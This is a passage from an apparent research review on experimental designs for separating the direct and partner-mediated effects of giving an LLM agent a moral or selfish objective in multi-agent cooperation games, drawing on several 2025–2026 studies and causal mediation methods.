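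GPT-4o's response to its partner's behavior reversed between stories, which the averages don't show. In prisoner's dilemmas about honest reporting, without the bankruptcy rule, it cooperated in every round with a cooperator and in 6.7% of rounds with a defector. When the story was about privacy, it cooperated in 40% of rounds with a cooperator and 75% with a defector. As a partner, GPT-4o would amplify a treated agent's cooperation in the first story and offset it in the second. The size of the reversal is uncertain because each condition had only five runs, and the 40% comes from two runs of constant cooperation and three of constant defection.

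The payoffs may explain some of it. In one published example of the privacy story, two companies compete for 88 new users. If both respect privacy, they get 44 each. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other 22. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. A company that respects privacy therefore gets 22 fewer users than it would by violating it when its rival respects privacy, but only 8 fewer when its rival doesn't. A model that sometimes gives up profit on principle might do so more often when it would lose fewer users.

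With these payoffs, the companies together get 88 users if at least one of them respects privacy and 60 if neither does. The first company to do so adds 28 users, and the second adds none. A partner that reciprocates would raise the cooperation rate without raising the pair's payoff, because the benefit goes to the users, who aren't players. Moral behaviour can therefore increase without increasing group welfare as defined here.

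Claude's replies changed just as sharply with the stakes. When its partner always cooperated in the privacy story, Claude cooperated in every round if it couldn't go bankrupt and in 1.7% of rounds if it could. Measuring a partner's replies in one version of a game can evidently be useless for predicting its replies in another.

Backmann's team also had GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Deepseek-R1 play one another, using only the story about safe production. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated at high rates with all opponents, Deepseek-R1 at moderate rates and Llama erratically. In the prisoner's dilemma, Deepseek-R1 and Llama cooperated little with any opponent. These results broadly match how the models played with scripted partners. In the same story, without the bankruptcy rule, Deepseek-R1 gave 88% of its endowment with a scripted cooperator and 28% with a scripted defector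 in the public goods game, but almost never cooperated with either in the prisoner's dilemma.

These pairings show how behaviour varies with the opponent, but they don't isolate the effect of the opponent's values, because replacing GPT-4o with Llama changes the opponent's abilities and habits as well as whatever it tends to pursue.

### Whether a prompt effect carries over

If scripted tests predicted play between models, an experimenter could easily measure the effect of a new prompt without an adaptive partner. Ye and colleagues provide a good test of this because they made the same prompt changes in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against four fixed policies and between two copies of a model.

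The table shows how many percentage points each change moved a model's cooperation. The first number is the average absolute shift across the four policies, and the second is the absolute shift between two copies.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as a bullet list instead of prose | 27 → 75 | 32 → 78 | 7 → 36 | 10 → 1 |
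| Persona as a table instead of prose | 59 → 1 | 43 → 14 | 7 → 36 | 6 → 8 |
| Moral instead of standard description of the game | 12 → 19 | 6 → 1 | 3 → 9 | 2 → 2 |

The effects don't carry over in any regular way from scripted partners to copies of the same model. Turning the persona into a bullet list had a much larger effect between copies than against scripted partners for three of the models, while turning it into a table had a much smaller one for two of them. For GPT-5.2, the table was the more disruptive format against scripted partners but made almost no difference between copies.

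The larger effects probably come partly from feedback, as each copy reacts to the other's changed moves. But both copies received the new prompt, so the second number also includes the prompt's direct effect on each copy.

Suppose the moral description directly raises GPT-5.2's cooperation by 12 points, and that its cooperation also rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in its partner's. For the total rise to reach 19 points when both prompts change, that fraction must be about 0.4. If only one prompt changed, the treated agent's cooperation would then rise by about 14 points and its partner's by about 5. These figures depend on the assumption that the fraction is constant. The moral description also isn't a moral objective, because it still tells the model to maximise its own points.

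The same feedback model can't explain the results for the table format. If each copy offset the other's changes, feedback would shrink the effect, but with a constant response fraction between −1 and 1, it could shrink the effect by little more than half. For GPT-5.2, the effect shrank from 59 points to 1.

In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points a round with the table than with prose when its partner always cooperated. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest gap possible. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and defected in practically every round with the table, including the first.

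Two copies with the table, however, cooperated with each other in about 97% of rounds, which they could do only if they usually cooperated in the first round. GPT-5.2 had no partner moves to react to in that round, so some other difference between the settings must explain why it opened with defection in one and cooperation in the other.

The prompts may not have been identical. In the published templates, the history refers to an "opponent" in games against scripts and to the "other agent" in games between models. The simulation also records a defection whenever it fails twice to read a model's answer, so a formatting problem could look like selfishness. The two papers may also draw on different runs. Comparing scripted and adaptive partners shows the effect of the partner only if everything else the model reads, and the way its answers are recorded, stays the same.

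### What subtraction leaves in

Scripts keep the partners' rule fixed and also let experimenters measure how a model responds to behavior that other models might rarely produce. But the scripts in these three studies cover a narrow range. Most repeat one move or choose at random, and only tit-for-tat changes its moves in response to the model. None could process a prompt about the treated agent's objective.

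As the one-round example showed, subtracting the effect measured with a script from the effect measured with an adaptive partner doesn't generally give the partner-mediated effect, because the result depends on the script. The subtraction does give that effect if the script makes the same moves as the adaptive partner did before the change. Huynh's games show how large the error can be with other scripts. When Qwen replaced Gemini in one of six Gemini seats, the share of games that reached the target fell from 100% to 37%, a total effect of −63 percentage points.

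| Script in the other five seats | Effect of replacing Gemini with Qwen | Apparent effect of partners' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives 0 | 0 (always fails) | −63 |
| Always gives 2 | nearly −100 | nearly +37 |
| Always gives 4 | 0 (always succeeds) | −63 |

With two of the scripts, subtraction suggests that the Gemini partners caused the failures by reacting badly to Qwen. With the remaining script, it suggests that they prevented failure in more than a third of the games.

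The script that always gives 2 is the right comparison here because Gemini almost always gave exactly 2 units a round when it played with copies of itself. The effect measured with this script is therefore close to the direct effect, and +37 points is a reasonable first estimate of the mediated effect. In the games that succeeded, either some player gave extra units to cover Qwen's last round or Qwen contributed in that round after all. Extra units count as a reaction if the Gemini seats gave more because Qwen had fallen behind, but not if Qwen happened to give 4 in an earlier round. With only 30 games, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 54%, and the scripted games used a different mix of risks.

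Most models are less predictable than Gemini was here, and no simple script would reproduce their old moves. An experimenter would have to record and replay those moves, or report the scripted and adaptive results separately without subtracting one from the other.

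## Language-model groups with a few altruistic or selfish members

Swapping one model for another, as Huynh and colleagues did in their mixed games, changes more than an agent's goals. Giving some copies of the same model a different instruction is cleaner. Three recent studies do this, but only one reports how the agents without the new instruction behaved, and that study changed two agents at once.

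### Composition and reaction

Suppose five copies of a model play prisoner's dilemmas with each other and cooperate in 40% of rounds. An experimenter then tells two of them to be cooperative, and those two cooperate in 90% of rounds. Even if the other three play as before, the group's cooperation rate rises to 60%. This rise is called a composition effect because it comes only from the change in the group's makeup, while a reaction is a change in how the other three behave.

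| What the three untouched agents do | Their cooperation | Group average | Change from composition | Change from reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play as before | 40% | 60.0% | +20 | 0 |
| Cooperate more | 54% | 68.4% | +20 | +8.4 |
| Cooperate less | 31% | 54.6% | +20 | −5.4 |

The group average rises in every row, so a higher average doesn't show whether the partners reacted well, badly or not at all. The experimenter has to measure the partners separately and compare them with agents in a group where nobody got the instruction.

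If only one agent changes, composition corresponds to the part of the effect that comes from that agent's own moves, and reaction to the part that comes from its partners' moves. If two agents change, they can also react to each other, and the composition column includes that reaction.

### Two cooperators among five

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *SODE* with five small open models. In each episode, every agent in a group of five plays one ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the others, with the payoffs of the opening example. The agents don't know whom they are playing, but they read an anonymised record of earlier episodes. A group has zero, two or five "resilient cooperators", named after the people in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. The other agents get only the standard prompt, which tells them to maximise their own score.

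The cooperators' instruction is closer to a strategy than to a moral objective. It tells an agent to cooperate with cooperators, punish defection briefly, forgive quickly and not defect just because the game is about to end. It also names sustained cooperation as the goal, but a model could follow the rules without pursuing that goal.

The table shows how the untouched agents' cooperation changed when the group included two resilient cooperators, and the results of a separate test with scripted opponents, discussed below. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, while the instruction-tuned models give only a short justification.

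| Model | Type | Scripted test: cooperation with generous minus extortionate scripts (points) | Group test: change in untouched agents' cooperation (points) | Probability that the group change is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +53 | +14.2 | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +33 | +11.8 | about 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +2 | +0.9 | 92% |
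| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +7 | −8.9 | about 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −11.5 | about 0% |
| All reasoning models | | +29 | +9.0 | about 100% |
| All instruction-tuned models | | −3 | −10.1 | 4% |

The group estimates come from a Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly reweights the data many times to produce a range of plausible values. Jung and colleagues report the median of these values and the share above zero, but no intervals. Those shares may also imply too much certainty. Agents read the record of earlier episodes, so episodes within a group aren't independent, and a bootstrap that treated them as independent would understate the uncertainty.

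Two cooperative members made the other Qwen and DeepSeek agents more cooperative, had little effect on the Olmo agents, and made the Gemma and Llama agents less cooperative. The figures exclude the two instructed agents, so these changes reflect how the other agents reacted rather than the instructed agents' own behavior.

These figures are averages over two kinds of match, though. An untouched agent plays two of its four matches with resilient cooperators and two with other untouched agents. Qwen's 14-point rise could therefore be 28 points with the cooperators and none with other untouched agents. It could also be 14 points with both, if agents that have met cooperators in earlier episodes start to trust everyone. In that case, part of the reaction would happen in matches without a treated agent, as in the simulations by Mao and colleagues.

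The averages also don't translate directly into group welfare, because an extra cooperative move is worth more when the partner defects.

### Why cooperators might reduce cooperation

Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant, meaning they keep cooperating with partners that exploit them. Passive compliance would explain a reaction of zero, but not a negative one.

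Llama's results against scripted opponents suggest a better explanation for its behavior. It was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated. An agent that does this, for whatever reason, will cooperate less when its partners become more cooperative.

Gemma shows a weak tendency in the opposite direction (14 points), so the same explanation doesn't work. The behaviour of its resilient cooperators may matter more. Jung and colleagues record the round in which an agent first defects, from 1 to 10, or 11 if it never does. Gemma's cooperators first defected 6.5 rounds earlier when three of the five agents were untouched than when all five were cooperators. Since the highest possible score is 11, the cooperators in the mixed groups must have first defected at about round 4.5 or earlier, on average. The untouched Gemma agents in mixed groups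 first defected 2.9 rounds earlier than those in groups without cooperators.

The instruction to punish may have started quarrels that Gemma's ordinary agents would have avoided, though the data can't settle who started them. But Gemma's untouched agents were clearly not reacting to steady cooperation. For all five models, the resilient cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups than among themselves, by 3.5 points (Qwen) to 23.5 points (Gemma).

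Halving the results wouldn't give the effect of a single cooperator. Each untouched agent would play a cooperator in a quarter of its matches instead of half, but the cooperator would also have no other cooperator to play with and would meet four agents that might provoke it.

### Does the scripted test predict the group test?

In the scripted test, each model played 30-round games against the four scripts that Hilbe and colleagues used with people. People had cooperated 33.5 points more with the generous scripts than with the others, and DeepSeek's difference was almost the same. Qwen's difference was larger, while the other three models showed little or no difference or cooperated less with the generous scripts.

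If such a test predicted reactions in groups, an experimenter could choose partners with little effort before running any group. At first sight the table is encouraging, because the two tests rank the five models in the same order except that Olmo and Gemma swap places. A random ranking would have a 5 in 120 chance of agreeing at least this well. The scripted score also predicts reactions better than the label "reasoning model", since it correctly identifies Olmo as the reasoning model that hardly reacts.

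But there are only five models, so the correlation between the two columns, about 0.91, has a wide 95% interval, from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. The models also aren't fully independent, since the DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen model. All five have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and only two are instruction-tuned. For Gemma, the scripted test predicts the wrong sign.

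There is also reason to expect such misses, because the scripted score measures only how a model responds to a fixed difference between two kinds of opponent. The reaction in a group also depends on how much the instructed agents' behaviour differs from that of the agents they replace. If a model already cooperates most of the time, telling two copies to cooperate changes little for the others, however responsive they are. A better prediction would account for both the model's responsiveness and the size of the change in behaviour.

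A model's scripted score can also change with its prompt. In its reasoning, Qwen often treated the opponent's chance of cooperating as a constant p and compared 3p points for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, so defecting always looked better. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total raised Qwen's score from +53 to +80. Jung and colleagues compare the +80 with the +29 average for three reasoning models, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Llama's score barely moved, from −12 to −10. The reminder also raised Qwen's cooperation in groups with two resilient cooperators. A partner's reaction to another agent's values can therefore depend heavily on a sentence in its own prompt that is unrelated to values.

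Scripts also leave out reactions to information. In one-round games, Jung and colleagues showed each model a stranger's reputation score and recent moves. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with 53 points for the reasoning models. So Gemma and Llama respond to evidence that a partner is cooperative, at least when the prompt presents it as a score. They might react positively to being told a treated agent's moral objective even where they react negatively to its moves, although nobody in this study tried telling them.

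### One more selfish member

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, study much larger groups by having models write their strategies in advance. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a Collective or a Selfish attitude, first in words and then as code. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, so that the results would not depend on one word. In a game about a shared resource, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective ones.

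The team then formed groups of 4 to 256 players by drawing at random from one model's two sets, and ran each mixture 200 times, with 20 rounds per run. The agents are scripts that can respond to how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, but they never learn anyone's attitude.

Random draws give this design an advantage over SODE. Two mixtures that differ by one seat have, on average, the same kinds of members in all the other seats, so the difference in their welfare estimates the total effect of changing one agent's attitude, even though no single group changed. But Willis and colleagues report welfare only for the whole group, so their results don't separate the effects of composition and reaction.

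In the public goods game, each contribution adds 1 point to the group's total. Welfare stayed fairly high for Gemini even when every member was Selfish, but it collapsed for Claude and GPT when around 40% of members were Collective.

The paper prints the most typical strategy from each set, and GPT's two show how such a collapse can happen. Its Collective strategy contributes in the first round, and then as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Its Selfish strategy contributes nothing at first, starts contributing once at least half of the others have contributed two rounds in a row, and contributes nothing in the last round. In a group of 16 with only these two strategies, the code produces the following results over 20 rounds.

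| One agent turns Selfish | Contributions before | Contributions after | Lost from that agent | Lost from its partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective members fall from 9 to 8 | 299 | 296 | 3 | 0 |
| Collective members fall from 8 to 7 | 296 | 7 | 20 | 269 |
| Collective members fall from 7 to 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The group loses 3, 289 or 1 points from the same change of attitude, depending on who else is in it. Almost all of the 289-point loss comes from how the other agents react. With seven Collective members, first-round contributions fall short of half, so the Collective agents stop contributing and the Selfish ones never start. Comparing only a fully Collective group (320 contributions) with a fully Selfish one (none) would suggest a loss of 20 points per agent, which isn't close to any of the three actual losses.

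Real mixtures contain hundreds of strategies with different thresholds, so the average curve is smoother than this. We can still roughly separate composition from reaction using some published totals. Willis and colleagues simulated a population in which users tend to copy the model and attitude of users who earn more. They scored welfare from 0%, when nobody ever contributes, to 100%, when everybody always does. In this game, that score equals the share of moves that are contributions.

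| Public goods game, end of the simulation | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective share of the population | 40% | 11% |
| Welfare score | 65% | 4% |

In groups of 4, the Selfish agents must have contributed in at least 42% of their moves, because the Collective agents can account for no more than 40 of the 65 percentage points. In groups of 64, the Collective agents can have contributed in no more than about 36% of their moves, even if the Selfish agents never contributed. The groups' composition alone would not produce these rates, because the Selfish agents' behaviour in the simulation depended on which agents they played with. When the team ran each strategy through every possible history of a short four-player game, the Selfish strategies contributed only 8% to 14% of the time.

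Imitation adds another route besides composition and reaction. When a Selfish agent earns more than its neighbours, the neighbours' users may switch their own agents to the Selfish attitude, which changes the partners' objectives as well as their moves. A long-run study would have to count this effect separately.

More Collective members don't always help, either. In the team's collective-risk game, the group needs only half its members to contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. All three models did best when about half the group was Collective and half Selfish, because mostly Collective groups gave too much. In this game, changing one more agent from Selfish to Collective can lower welfare even if its partners don't change their behavior.

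### Fishers who can rewrite their instructions

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated fishing villages where none, five or all of the ten villagers start with an altruistic rule, such as preserving the lake for future generations. The rest start with a selfish rule, such as catching as much as possible while there are fish. The team ran each of seven models ten times per condition, with either slow or fast fish regrowth, and recorded how many rounds each village lasted, up to 50.

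The share of altruists mattered little on average. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in survival in both environments, and the effect was statistically significant only with fast regrowth (p = 0.03). With slow regrowth, villages of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer if they started altruistic, while villages of smaller models soon failed however they started. With fast regrowth, villages of several smaller models did better if they started selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

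It is hard to tell from these results how one agent's values affect others, because the design changes at least five villagers at a time and the outcome is measured for the whole village. A run also ends as soon as one villager starves, so an altruist who eats too little can end it for everyone, including partners who are doing well.

To measure how selfish villagers react to altruists, the researchers would have to compare the effort of selfish villagers in mixed villages with their effort in wholly selfish ones. Comparing catches wouldn't be enough, because a villager's catch in the simulation is proportional to its effort times the number of fish in the lake. If altruists leave twice as many fish, a selfish neighbour catches twice as many with the same effort, so its payoff changes even though its behaviour doesn't.

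Even that comparison would mix several effects. After every round, each villager rewrites its personal rule, proposes a rule for the village and votes, and the winning text goes into everyone's prompt. Altruists can therefore change their neighbours' instructions as well as what their neighbours see. An altruist may also become selfish within a few rounds, so after the first round "altruistic" describes an agent's starting objective and not necessarily its current one.

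The team also tested three of the models without some of these channels. When villagers could vote but not see how their peers were doing, villages that started selfish lasted 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 for all villages in that version. With neither channel, the average was 16. The vote apparently gave selfish villagers a way to agree on limits. The version with neither channel is the most useful for isolating the effect of one agent's objective, because villagers can then influence each other only through the fish they catch.

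### Whether models react as people do

Experimenters sometimes use language models as stand-ins for people. For this to work, a model's partners must react as people would and also match people's average level of cooperation.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, checked both against an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tested nine open models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Llama 4 also reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off.

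The agents' reactions to their neighbours were much further from people's. The researchers calculated how often a player cooperated given its own last move and the share of its neighbours that had just cooperated. On the fixed grid, Llama 4's rates differed from people's by about 40 percentage points for players who had just cooperated and by about 24 points for players who had just defected. Among players who had just defected, a larger share of cooperating neighbours also shifted Llama 4's cooperation rate in the opposite direction from people's, so an experimenter using these agents would wrongly predict whether one more cooperative neighbour makes a recent defector more or less likely to cooperate.

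The mismatch varied across conditions. When players got new neighbours every round, the error after a defection was only about 5 points, but the error after cooperation was still 34. Twenty repeated runs gave nearly the same curves, so chance in a single run does not explain the mismatch.

The model agents were also too similar to one another. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 points for people and 7 for the models. The partner-mediated effect in a human group depends heavily on how many members are conditional cooperators, and a group made of copies of one model would rarely show the same range of behavior as people.

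Two details of the set-up limit the comparison. The payoffs are unusual because a player earns zero against a defector whether it cooperates or defects, so it loses nothing by cooperating. The prompt also told the models that their neighbours were human, which the researchers say substantially affected behaviour.

When agents that chose at random made up 20% of the grid, the error after cooperation fell from about 40 points to 26. Some of that improvement probably comes from averaging the random agents in with the model agents. The reaction curves include every player, and a random agent cooperates half the time whatever its neighbours do. Because random agents cooperate more often than the model agents, they would make up about 30% of the players who had just cooperated. Suppose people in some situation cooperate 60% of the time and the model agents 20%. If 30% of the players are random,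 the simulated rate rises to 29% and the error falls from 40 points to 31, although no model agent has changed its behaviour. Separate curves for the model agents would show whether they had reacted to their random neighbours.

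## Experiments that measure both parts

An experiment that measures both the direct and the partner-mediated effect must randomise one agent's moral objective, keep its partner's objective unchanged, and create the mixed combinations that do not occur in ordinary play. None of the studies described so far does all of this, although Jung and colleagues come closest by separately measuring the agents whose objectives they did not change.

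*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a mediation analysis, though not of a game. A language model programmed with a duty-based morality made people more inclined towards duty-based judgements, and this shift made them less willing to support new policies such as legal euthanasia. The indirect effect was significantly negative for agreement with 10 policies and for 11 voting intentions. But an experimenter can't randomly assign people a moral inclination, so other differences between people could explain part of the link between that inclination and their views.

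Randomising the objective alone doesn't solve this problem. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) prove that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range of indirect effects consistent with such an experiment always includes zero. If experimenters ran only honest games and recorded whether the partner cooperated and whether the group reached a target, they couldn't tell from the data alone whether the partner's reaction helped or harmed.

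### Four cells in a one-round game

An experiment with a one-round game needs four groups of games, or cells, one for each combination of the treated agent's actual objective and the objective its partner is told the agent has.

1. Assign the treated agent the selfish or the moral instruction at random.
2. Independently assign the sentence that describes the treated agent to its partner.
3. Run the two agents in separate sessions, so that neither can see the other's prompt.
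4. Work out group welfare in each game and average it within each cell.

The four averages are the welfare values from the one-round example, and the direct effect, the mediated effect and the interaction follow by subtraction.

This design applies the idea of the nicotine-free cigarette, which Robins and Richardson proposed in 2010. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes the corresponding four-arm trial, where nicotine and the other toxins are each present or absent. An ordinary smoking trial contains only two of those arms. The paper gives two conditions under which they predict the other two. For the game, the conditions are:

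- The partner's move depends on what it is told and not on the treated agent's actual objective.
- Among games where the partner made the same move, welfare depends on the treated agent's actual objective and not on what the partner was told.

Separate sessions guarantee the first condition in a one-round game, but the second can still fail. In the earlier example with two unrecorded game descriptions, a moral agent and a cooperating partner earn 5.8 points on average if the partner heard "moral" and 6 if it heard "selfish", because a partner that cooperates after hearing "selfish" must have had the description that also makes the moral agent more cooperative. The prediction from the honest games is therefore 4.82 points for the mixed cell, while the true value is 4.70. Running the mixed cell gives the right value and tests the prediction, although detecting the 0.12-point gap would take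 about 1,200 games in that cell. Recording the description takes much less work.

Adding scripted partners would not reveal such a hidden factor. In the paper's medical example, some people choose for themselves whether to take ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, while others join a trial that assigns it at random and gives them access to a clinic for side effects. A general willingness to take medicine affects both who takes ivermectin outside the trial and who accepts treatment at the clinic inside it. Randomising both trial membership and the drug would not reveal this common cause, but offering the clinic to the people who choose for themselves would. In the games, scripting partners corresponds to assigning the drug, and running the mixed cells corresponds to offering the clinic.

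The announcement may also leave out something the partner would learn in practice. If partners in a real deployment can read the treated agent's whole prompt, the experimenter should also run some games where they can, and compare these with the honest cells. A difference would mean that partners react to something in the prompt that the one-sentence announcement omits.

### Setting the partner's move

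Imai and colleagues propose several other designs, including a parallel design in which the experimenter randomises only the treatment in half of the games and both the treatment and the mediator in the other half. Partners adapt in the first half and follow randomly assigned scripts in the second. The experimenter then subtracts the average direct effect with scripted partners from the total effect with adaptive partners.

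This method works only if a change in the partner's move has the same effect under either objective, which it doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma. The condition must also hold in every game, not just on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population where it holds only on average, and the method estimates an indirect effect of 0 when the true effect is 1.

Their crossover design is more useful here. Each subject goes through the experiment twice, the second time with the opposite treatment and the mediator held at its first value. In their example, a researcher could send out real résumés from Black applicants, then send the same résumés with white-sounding names to similar employers. The qualifications stay the same, and only the employers' impression of race changes. In a game, the partner's sequence of moves corresponds to the résumé and would be held fixed.

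The design requires that the first treatment does not affect the second result, and that subjects respond to an assigned mediator as they would to a natural one. Language models can meet the first requirement because each game can start with an empty memory, unless the provider updates the model between games. As a partial check, Imai and colleagues suggest leaving the mediator free for some subjects in the second period and comparing their results with those from the first period.

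Other designs work when a researcher can influence a mediator but not set it. These might suit experiments with human partners, whose moves nobody can set, but the results apply only to the people whose moves change in response to the influence.

### Live substitution in repeated games

In a repeated game, a partner that is told "selfish" soon sees how the treated agent actually plays. Live substitution controls what the partner sees in every round by having it play the whole game with a copy of the treated agent that still has the old objective. After each round, a program passes the partner's move to a second game, where an agent with the new objective receives it as its opponent's move. The experimenter calculates welfare in the second game from the new agent's moves and the moves passed to it.

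This splits the treatment in another way, into the objective of the copy that the partner faces and the objective of the agent that receives the partner's moves. An experimenter can disclose objectives without lying to the partner, because a partner told that its opponent is selfish really is playing with a selfish agent. The receiving agent, however, falsely believes that its opponent can see its moves. It can still react to the moves it receives, unlike the treated agent in the third world of *Agent-Specific Effects*.

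Cleanly separable components can be hard to find. Andrews and Didelez point out that in knee surgery, the quality of the artificial knee and of the surgeon probably both affect the mediator, walking speed. In a repeated game, the obstacle is the treated agent's early moves, which are the recanting witness described earlier. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) discusses strategies that assign such a variable to either the mediator's component or the outcome's, and argues that they change the original causal question. Live substitution also changes the question, because the partner and the receiving agent respond to different early moves.

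The earlier two-round example shows how this changes the numbers. In the second round, the treated agent repeats its first move and the partner copies that move.

| Expected welfare over two rounds | Partner plays a selfish copy | Partner plays a moral copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game between the partner and the copy | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Selfish agent receives the partner's moves | 8.32 | 9.36 |
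| Moral agent receives the partner's moves | 9.76 | 10.48 |

As with randomly drawn recordings, the correct baseline is the selfish receiver's 8.32 points, not the 8.00 from the ordinary game, so the direct effect is 9.76 − 8.32 = 1.44 points.

All six values come from two kinds of run. In each run, the partner plays against one copy of the agent, but both a selfish copy and a moral copy receive the partner's moves.

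It is safer to use independent random draws for the copy and the receiving agents, and to reduce noise by running more games. Giving them the same random seed would change the answer as well as the noise. If both agents cooperated whenever the same random number fell below their cooperation rate, the selfish receiver would repeat the selfish copy's moves exactly, and the direct effect would be 1.60 instead of 1.44. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a draft on tracing outcomes through chains of AI steps, reports that shared randomness also breaks down if the sampler sorts possible words by probability, and that exact repetition depends less on the seed than on whether other requests processed at the same time affect the model's output. Shared draws can also make single runs misleading. In Mahale's test chain, a step that clearly influenced the result had a total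 effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and mediated effects cancelled.

### When the replies make no sense

With a frozen partner, live substitution gives the same average results as replaying fresh recordings of old games. Live substitution ensures that every run has a new partner game and that all the agents use the same model version. Recordings are cheaper, and other researchers can reuse them after the provider withdraws the model. But if one recording appears in twenty games, those games share a partner history, so they aren't twenty independent results.

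In both methods, the agent receives moves that were not made in response to its own. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with a selfish copy and therefore defects from the second round on. A moral agent that cooperated in the first round then sees a defection it did nothing to provoke. If the experimenter also passes on messages, the agent might read "you defected, so I will as well". It may decide that its partner is hostile or broken, and its response becomes part of the measured direct effect. It is therefore better to pass on only moves where possible, and to study messages in a separate experiment.

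The experimenter can at least measure how strange the replies are by calculating, as Mahale suggests, how likely the system would have been to take each action that is held fixed. In the test chain, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. Holding the later step at its recorded action was plausible in 90% of cases when the earlier action stayed the same, but in only 10% when it changed. These two figures average about 50% however reliable the copying is, so the average provides no information.

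A fresh copy of the partner can read the receiving agent's actual history and give the probability that it would make the move that was passed on. The experimenter should report this probability separately for rounds before and after the receiving agent's play departs from that of the agent in the game that supplied the moves. A low probability in the later rounds means that partners would rarely behave this way beside a moral agent. The direct effect still describes what would happen if they did, but Mahale recommends treating the mediated effect in such cases as a bound rather than an exact figure.

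### Changing one output or regenerating the game

Another method takes less compute: change the treated agent's objective at points in recorded histories and record only its next move. Because the game doesn't continue, this method can miss most of an effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* includes both kinds of measurement, although it varies messages rather than objectives.

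Four small open models played ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The main outcome was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its move from the round before. Across all the games, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. The researchers then took histories from games with messages, removed only the partner's latest message, and calculated the expected switching rate from the model's new move probabilities.

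| Reduction in switching due to messages (percentage points) | Whole games | Latest message only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.4 |

The latest message alone appears to have no effect on Granite's switching, but messages over whole games remove most of it. The researchers think that earlier messages, the agent's own messages and the accumulated history probably account for the difference. Part of the gap may also come from the measurements. The whole-game figures count actual switches, while the latest-message figures use probabilities, and the recorded histories came from games that messages had already made steadier.

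The result of a one-step test also depends on the histories used. In a further test, the researchers gave Gemma either a self-interested message or one about mutual benefit. The self-interested message raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just played one move, and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just played the other. An agent tested only on histories from selfish games might never face the mutual cooperation that its new moral objective would produce.

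One-step tests are still a good way to check whether an instruction affects an agent's choices at all. The welfare effects need whole games.

### Writing the objective and checking that it took hold

The two instructions should differ in as little as possible besides the objective. These three sentences have 13 words each:

- **Selfish:** Choose the moves that make your own points total as high as possible.
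- **Moral:** Choose the moves that make the joint points total as high as possible.
- **Neutral:** Choose one move in each round and write it on its own line.

Comparison with the neutral version shows whether the selfish instruction changes the model's default behaviour. Using several paraphrases of each sentence would help separate the effect of the objective from that of its wording. The rest of the treated agent's prompt should not include an instruction to maximise its own points.

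The rules of the game need equally careful wording. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that telling an agent it can contribute to a shared group fund may itself encourage cooperation, and tests a version with more neutral verbs. Labelling the moves with letters, and swapping the letters at random between games, mostly avoids this problem. The layout of the game history should also stay the same, because changing it shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 6.2 points in experiments by Ye and colleagues.

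The experimenter can check whether the agent adopted the objective by giving separate copies of it a few choices that don't involve a partner's move. In the table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

| Choice | Highest total | Own payoff | Equal payoffs | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 / 3 or B: 5 / 0 | A | B | A | A |
| A: 3 / 3 or B: 2 / 6 | B | A | A | B |
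| A: 3 / 3 or B: 7 / 1 | B | B | A | A |

Each objective produces a different pattern of answers. An agent that was told to maximise the total but answers A, B, A is serving the other player instead. The prisoner's dilemma wouldn't reveal this, because cooperating is the best choice under both objectives.

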